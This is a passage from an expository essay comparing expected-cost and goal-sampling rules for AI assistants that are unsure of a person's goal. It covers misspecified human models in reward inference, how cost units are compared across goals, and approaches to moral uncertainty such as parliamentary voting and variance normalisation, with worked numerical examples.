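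Many assistants face both situations at once. A household robot can often work out what someone is cooking tonight by watching them, but it may never find out whether they would like the kitchen arranged differently unless it tries a new arrangement. A sensible design could use the expected-cost rule for tonight's goal and experiment only to learn lasting preferences, because the robot can use that knowledge many times.

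It also matters who bears the risk of an experiment. The person who tries the new dish also gets the better lunches afterwards. When a system serves thousands of people once each, its early users take the risk and later users benefit from what it learns. Slivkins and colleagues note that the early users may reasonably consider this unfair.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that learns from the results of its own choices over repeated rounds. In each round, a person has a preference that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant sees this reward, but not what any other response would have earned.

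Unlike the person at lunch, this person may have a different preference in every round. The assistant is learning what to do when the person takes a particular action, rather than trying to discover one lasting goal. The person is also learning which actions get the right response, so the two are building up a shared code.

The assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each action the person might take, and updates only the one it has just used. Each procedure keeps experimenting in case the person changes the code. The person has the harder task of planning a code for both of them and changing it rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn it.

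Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed code, chosen with hindsight. They prove that the pair can earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as the number of rounds increases. If the pair agree in advance on a way to signal changes of code, the shortfall grows only as √T. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

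These results show that an assistant can learn to help through trial and error without a prior over goals or a model of the person, but they depend on the person following a specific learning procedure, which real users are unlikely to do. They also don't compare goal sampling with the expected-cost rule. The lunch assistant is a simple case of a long interaction with a fixed preference, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave for future work.

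## Wrong beliefs and goals without a common scale

The case against goal sampling has mostly relied on the goal posterior being accurate. If it isn't, randomising seems to protect against the error with little downside, as in the puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and the sampling assistant sometimes helped anyway.

The example with L, R and M shows how much this protection helps. Suppose the true goal is B, so L costs 20, R costs 4 and M costs 6, but the assistant believes A is more likely.

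| Probability the assistant gives A | Expected-cost rule | Goal-sampling rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 (takes M) | 12 |
| 0.7 | 6 (takes M) | 15.2 |
| 0.85 | 6 (takes M) | 17.6 |
| 0.9 | 20 (takes L) | 18.4 |
| 0.99 | 20 (takes L) | 19.84 |

When the assistant gives the wrong goal a probability of 0.7, hedging still protects against the mistake. Sampling helps only when that probability is above 0.875, and it always saves less than 2. The saving also shrinks as the mistake gets worse, because an assistant that gives the correct goal, B, a probability of 1% samples it only 1% of the time.

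The assistant can't tell when it is in one of the bad rows. Suppose it often gives A a probability of 0.9, and A turns out to be the goal in a fraction r of those cases. Taking L then costs 20 − 16r on average and sampling costs 18.4 − 12.8r, so sampling is better only if r is below one-half, meaning that the goal the assistant considers 90% likely is wrong more often than right. A designer who knew that would do better to correct the probabilities than to sample. At r = 0.5, L and sampling both cost 12, while M still costs 6.

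Sampling is worth more when a single try can correct the belief, as with the lunch assistant. Suppose the person likes the new style of food, but the assistant gives this only a 10% chance. If it follows the expected-value rule, it orders the usual dish forever and loses 0.4 a day. If it samples, it first orders the new dish on the tenth day on average, after losing 3.6 in total. With an initial probability of 0.1%, the average loss from sampling would be about 400, and with a probability of zero the assistant would never try the new dish.

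### How the posterior goes wrong

An assistant can become overconfident just by overestimating how efficient people are. In the exp(−βQ) model, β represents that efficiency. Suppose a step left costs the person one unit less than a step right if the goal is A, and one unit more if the goal is B. A left step then multiplies the odds of A by e^β. If the person's real β is 1 and the goals start out equally likely, the probability of A should rise to 0.73. An assistant that assumes a β of 3 raises it to 0.95 and takes L, which has a true expected cost of 8.3, compared with 6 for M. Sampling a goal from the same inflated posterior has a true expected cost of about 8.7.

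Underestimating β does less damage here than overestimating it. The assistant keeps hedging for too long, but M's cost is never more than 2 above that of the best action.

Real people also depart from the model in ways that no value of β can capture. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a robot that knew how a simulated person was irrational with one that always assumed the exp(−βQ) model. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot that assumes the exp(−βQ) model concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

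A robot can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who has no real chance to judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true goal, of the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite goal. The paper also finds that some errors of this kind do much less harm than others, so a designer may be able to favour the less harmful ones.

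Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases in behaviour, if chosen by an adversary, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. This helps the expected-cost rule, because if its estimate of every action's expected cost is within δ of the truth, the action it picks is at most 2δ worse than the best one. Sampling has no such guarantee, since it can pick an action much worse than the best one even when every estimate is exact.

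### A goal that isn't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the assistant's list, even if none of them is right. Suppose the list contains only A and B, and the assistant expects a person with goal A to step left 80% of the time and a person with goal B to do so 20% of the time. The person actually wants something straight ahead and wanders a little, stepping left 55% of the time.

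After 100 steps, about 55 will typically have gone left and 45 right. Each left step multiplies the odds of A by four and each right step divides them by four, so a lead of ten multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The assistant is now practically certain of A, although A predicts the behaviour very badly. It goes left under both rules, and randomising doesn't help because the assistant can only draw goals on its list.

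One remedy is to add a "none of these" option with a vague prediction, such as left or right with equal probability. In this example, that option makes the 100 steps about five million times as likely as A does, so it would become far more probable than A even from a starting probability of 1%. The designer still has to decide what the assistant should do for a goal it can't name. The obvious choices are to stand back or ask, and the expected-cost rule also needs a cost for being wrong about this.

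Hedging sometimes helps, by luck, when the person's goal is not on the robot's list. While A and B remain about equally likely, a robot that minimises expected cost takes M, which also suits someone who wants something straight ahead. But if the person wants the robot to stay still, M may be no better than L or R.

### Changing the units

The expected-cost rule adds up costs from different goals, so it matters what units they are in. Adding a constant to all of one goal's costs has no effect, as in the earlier case where goal B was a much longer job. Multiplying them is another matter. Here is the example again with goal B's costs multiplied by ten:

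| Action | If the goal is A | If the goal is B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | 4 | 200 |
| R | 20 | 40 |
| M | 6 | 60 |

At p = 0.9, the expected costs are 23.6 for L, 22 for R and 11.4 for M, so the rule switches from L to M. At p = 0.5, they are 102 for L, 30 for R and 33 for M, so the rule chooses R instead of the hedge.

Neither change affects which action is best for each goal. Goal sampling, the most-likely-goal rule and voting use only those best actions and the posterior, so given the same posterior, they behave as before.

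Under the expected-cost rule, multiplying a goal's costs by ten has the same effect as multiplying its odds by ten. At p = 0.9 the odds of B are 1 to 9, and multiplying B's costs by ten makes them effectively 10 to 9. The rule then acts as if A had a probability of 0.47, well within the range where it hedges. A mistake about units can do as much damage as a large mistake about probabilities, and it is harder to notice because the posterior still looks correct.

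If B really is ten times as important as A, ignoring that difference is a defect. Suppose A is a biscuit and B is an insulin pen, both equally far away. Sampling treats them alike, and so does an expected-cost assistant that counts only steps.

### What behaviour doesn't reveal

Sometimes the common unit is easy to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measure every goal by the cost of the actions needed to achieve it, so their assistant can average costs across goals, whether those are gems or table settings. This assumes that an extra step matters equally whichever goal the person has.

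When the assistant has to infer the costs from behaviour, it can't check an assumption like this by watching someone pursue one goal at a time. A perfectly efficient person would act the same way if all the costs were ten times higher. With the exp(−βQ) model, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by Q, so a careless person with a lot at stake (a β of 1 and costs of 40) acts just like a careful person with little at stake (a β of 10 and costs of 4). A designer who fixes β at the same value for every goal has therefore chosen a scale for the costs, perhaps unintentionally.

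Choices *between* goals reveal how their costs compare. If one person might want either A or B, the assistant can ask how much delay on A they would accept to save a minute on B, and use the answer as an exchange rate between the two costs.

There may be no such answer when the goals belong to different people. Economists can represent a person's preferences with a utility function if those preferences are consistent enough, but the function's unit is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) that we can't tell from utility functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

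### Uncertainty about what is right

Moral philosophers have a very similar dispute about people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They call a person's degree of belief in a theory their *credence* in it, and the strength of the reasons for an option its *choiceworthiness*.

In Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence that the welfare of pigs also matters but that of clams is negligible, which favours the linguine, and 10% that all animals matter, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which permits either of the other two dishes.

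| Approach | What Kira eats |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the theory with the highest credence | Pork pie |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | Linguine |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Probably lentil curry |
| Draw one theory at random | Pork pie 40% of the time, otherwise linguine or curry |

*Maximising expected choiceworthiness* is the moral version of the expected-cost rule. Its main attraction is that it accounts for how much is at stake. Eating the pie instead of the curry makes a small difference to Kira's welfare and a large one to the pig's. The main objection is that moral theories don't provide a way to convert one theory's values into another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than breaking the rule against killing is according to a theory that forbids it. It isn't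 clear that anything could settle this, given that at least one of the theories is false.

One reply is to compare theories using what they have in common. Someone who is certain that welfare matters but unsure whether beauty does too can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same either way. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* proposes a deliberately modest version of this, comparing theories only within classes that share strong enough principles. It is much less helpful for comparing utilitarianism with Kant's ethics.

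Even with an exchange rate between theories, one with a tiny credence can determine what someone should do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of their credence to a view on which a lie is justified only if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views value a life equally, this person should refuse to lie even to save billions of people. A defender of this result can reply that some theories do have higher stakes, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory.

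*My Favourite Theory* is the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, so it needs no exchange rates between theories. But it ignores stakes, and its recommendations depend on how finely one divides theories, just as the most-likely-goal rule depended on whether the designer counted two bowls as one goal. A defender can reply that the objection about stakes assumes the comparisons that are in doubt.

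In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) gave up the view he had defended because of an argument that uses no comparisons between theories. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. You then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory the paper supported and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory always recommends the bold option. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so always choosing the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. The same is true of the second theory, so always choosing the safe option is better on both.

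You could avoid this by settling on a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence.

Drawing a theory at random fails the same test. If you draw after reading the paper, you choose the bold option 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.64 on either theory. Drawing a theory beforehand and following it throughout is worth 3.7, still less than 4. Maximising expected choiceworthiness never leads you to choose the bold option in both cases, whatever fixed exchange rate you use. So even an arbitrary exchange rate is useful, because it keeps your choices consistent.

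### Giving each theory a chance

Newberry and Ord defend a different use of chance, in an imagined parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This *proportional chances voting* needs no exchange rates, and it stops a theory with 51% of the credence from deciding everything. Even a large group of delegates has a reason to offer compromises, because an option they hate could win with a single vote. In Kira's case, most delegates strongly object to the pie and some to the linguine, so they would probably settle on the curry.

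Bargaining makes this quite different from goal sampling, in which a single theory determines the action. Bargaining may also produce compromises that the expected-cost rule can't. In the original L, R and M example, the expected-cost rule never chooses M once M costs more than 12, whatever the exchange rate. Newberry and Ord argue that a middling option can still be more appropriate than one that is barely acceptable under some theory.

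An agent that samples its goal might draw a terrible one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes a "doomsday button" that is abhorrent under moral theories with 99.9% of the credence and desirable under one with 0.1%. An agent that samples a theory at every step has a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps. Sampling only once, before the agent starts work, reduces the danger, but there could still be many draws, because many teams may deploy many agents and every change in credences would require a new draw.

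Newberry and Ord propose letting the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, then choosing the option with the most votes. This removes the danger but also the randomness, so the prospect of a lottery affects only the bargaining.

A person who can divide what they give, unlike an assistant at a locked door, also has no need to choose at random. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no existing account of moral uncertainty supports it.

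### Trolley problems in a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested ways to combine moral theories in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent pulls a switch to divert it towards one bystander. In their version, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes.

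Maximising expected choiceworthiness depends heavily on units. If pulling the switch scores −1 for deontology and the two theories have equal credence, the agent should pull it whenever X is above 2. If it scores −10 instead, which represents the same preferences, X has to be above 11. X only ranged from 1 to 10, so the agent would never pull the switch.

They then tried two voting methods that don't depend on units. In *Nash voting*, the researchers give each theory a limited number of votes and train the theories to compete with each other. In the basic problem, the theory with more credence determined the action, however many people were on the track. The method did no better in a problem with a good compromise, where the agent could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley, or redirect it towards two people. Pushing was the best option under utilitarianism and doing nothing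 was the best under deontology, so redirecting was the compromise. Apart from small glitches, the agent never redirected the trolley under Nash voting.

*Variance voting* was better at both. It divides each theory's Q-values by a measure of how spread out they are, weights them by credence, and adds them up. The agent redirected the trolley when the credences were close, took into account the number of people at risk, and made the same choices when deontology's scores were multiplied by ten.

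Ecoffet and Lehman also had to deal with the assumption behind QMDP. Ordinary Q-learning would calculate each theory's Q-values as if that theory controlled every later action. They call this an *illusion of control*, and avoid it by calculating each theory's Q-values as if the compromise policy will keep choosing the actions. An assistant could do the same for goals, but it would have to recalculate the values whenever the policy changes.

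The researchers designed these tiny problems to expose particular flaws, and they trained each variant once. The results show clearly how the methods differ, but not how often the differences would matter in a realistic task.

### Equal say

Variance voting is a form of *normalisation*, which rescales the theories so that their values all have the same spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend it as a way of giving theories with equal credence equal influence. In the example with L, R and M, making goal B's costs ten times larger also makes their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) ten times larger, so dividing by it restores the original choices. It would also cancel the tenfold increase if B were the insulin pen.

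Equalising the variance needs a justification, because other quantities could be equalised instead. Ted Lockhart, an early writer on moral uncertainty, suggested equalising the range between the best and worst options. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli replied that this was arbitrary, and that one could just as well equalise the distance from the average to the best.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think some ways of putting theories on a common scale are better than others. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1% in a theory on which all that matters is whether she breaks an absolute rule. Equalising the theories' ranges makes a single lie as bad as the whole difference between those extremes, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. Equalising their variances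 gives the absolute theory less weight. They show that, of the methods they consider, only variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both of their formal definitions of giving theories equal say.

The variance also depends on which options one counts. Suppose that in the original example, with A at 0.9, the assistant could also smash the plate, at a cost of 100 under goal A and 30 under goal B. The assistant would never choose this, but including it spreads out the costs under A much more than those under B, so normalisation shrinks A's costs more and the assistant switches from L to M. Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same effect when they added a disastrous option that neither theory favoured: the agent left the switch alone in many cases where it had previously pulled it.

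To avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues normalise over all the choices a person might ever face, weighted by how likely the person thought each one before having any evidence. This also lets a decision matter more under one theory than under another, but few people could work out the weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they aim to explain what makes a choice right, not how to make it. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone should do today depends on the probabilities they started with.

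The designer of an assistant can at least choose a definite set of situations to normalise over. Ecoffet and Lehman use the situations the agent meets while following its own policy. The scale then depends on the agent's credences, because changing them changes what the agent does and therefore which situations it meets.
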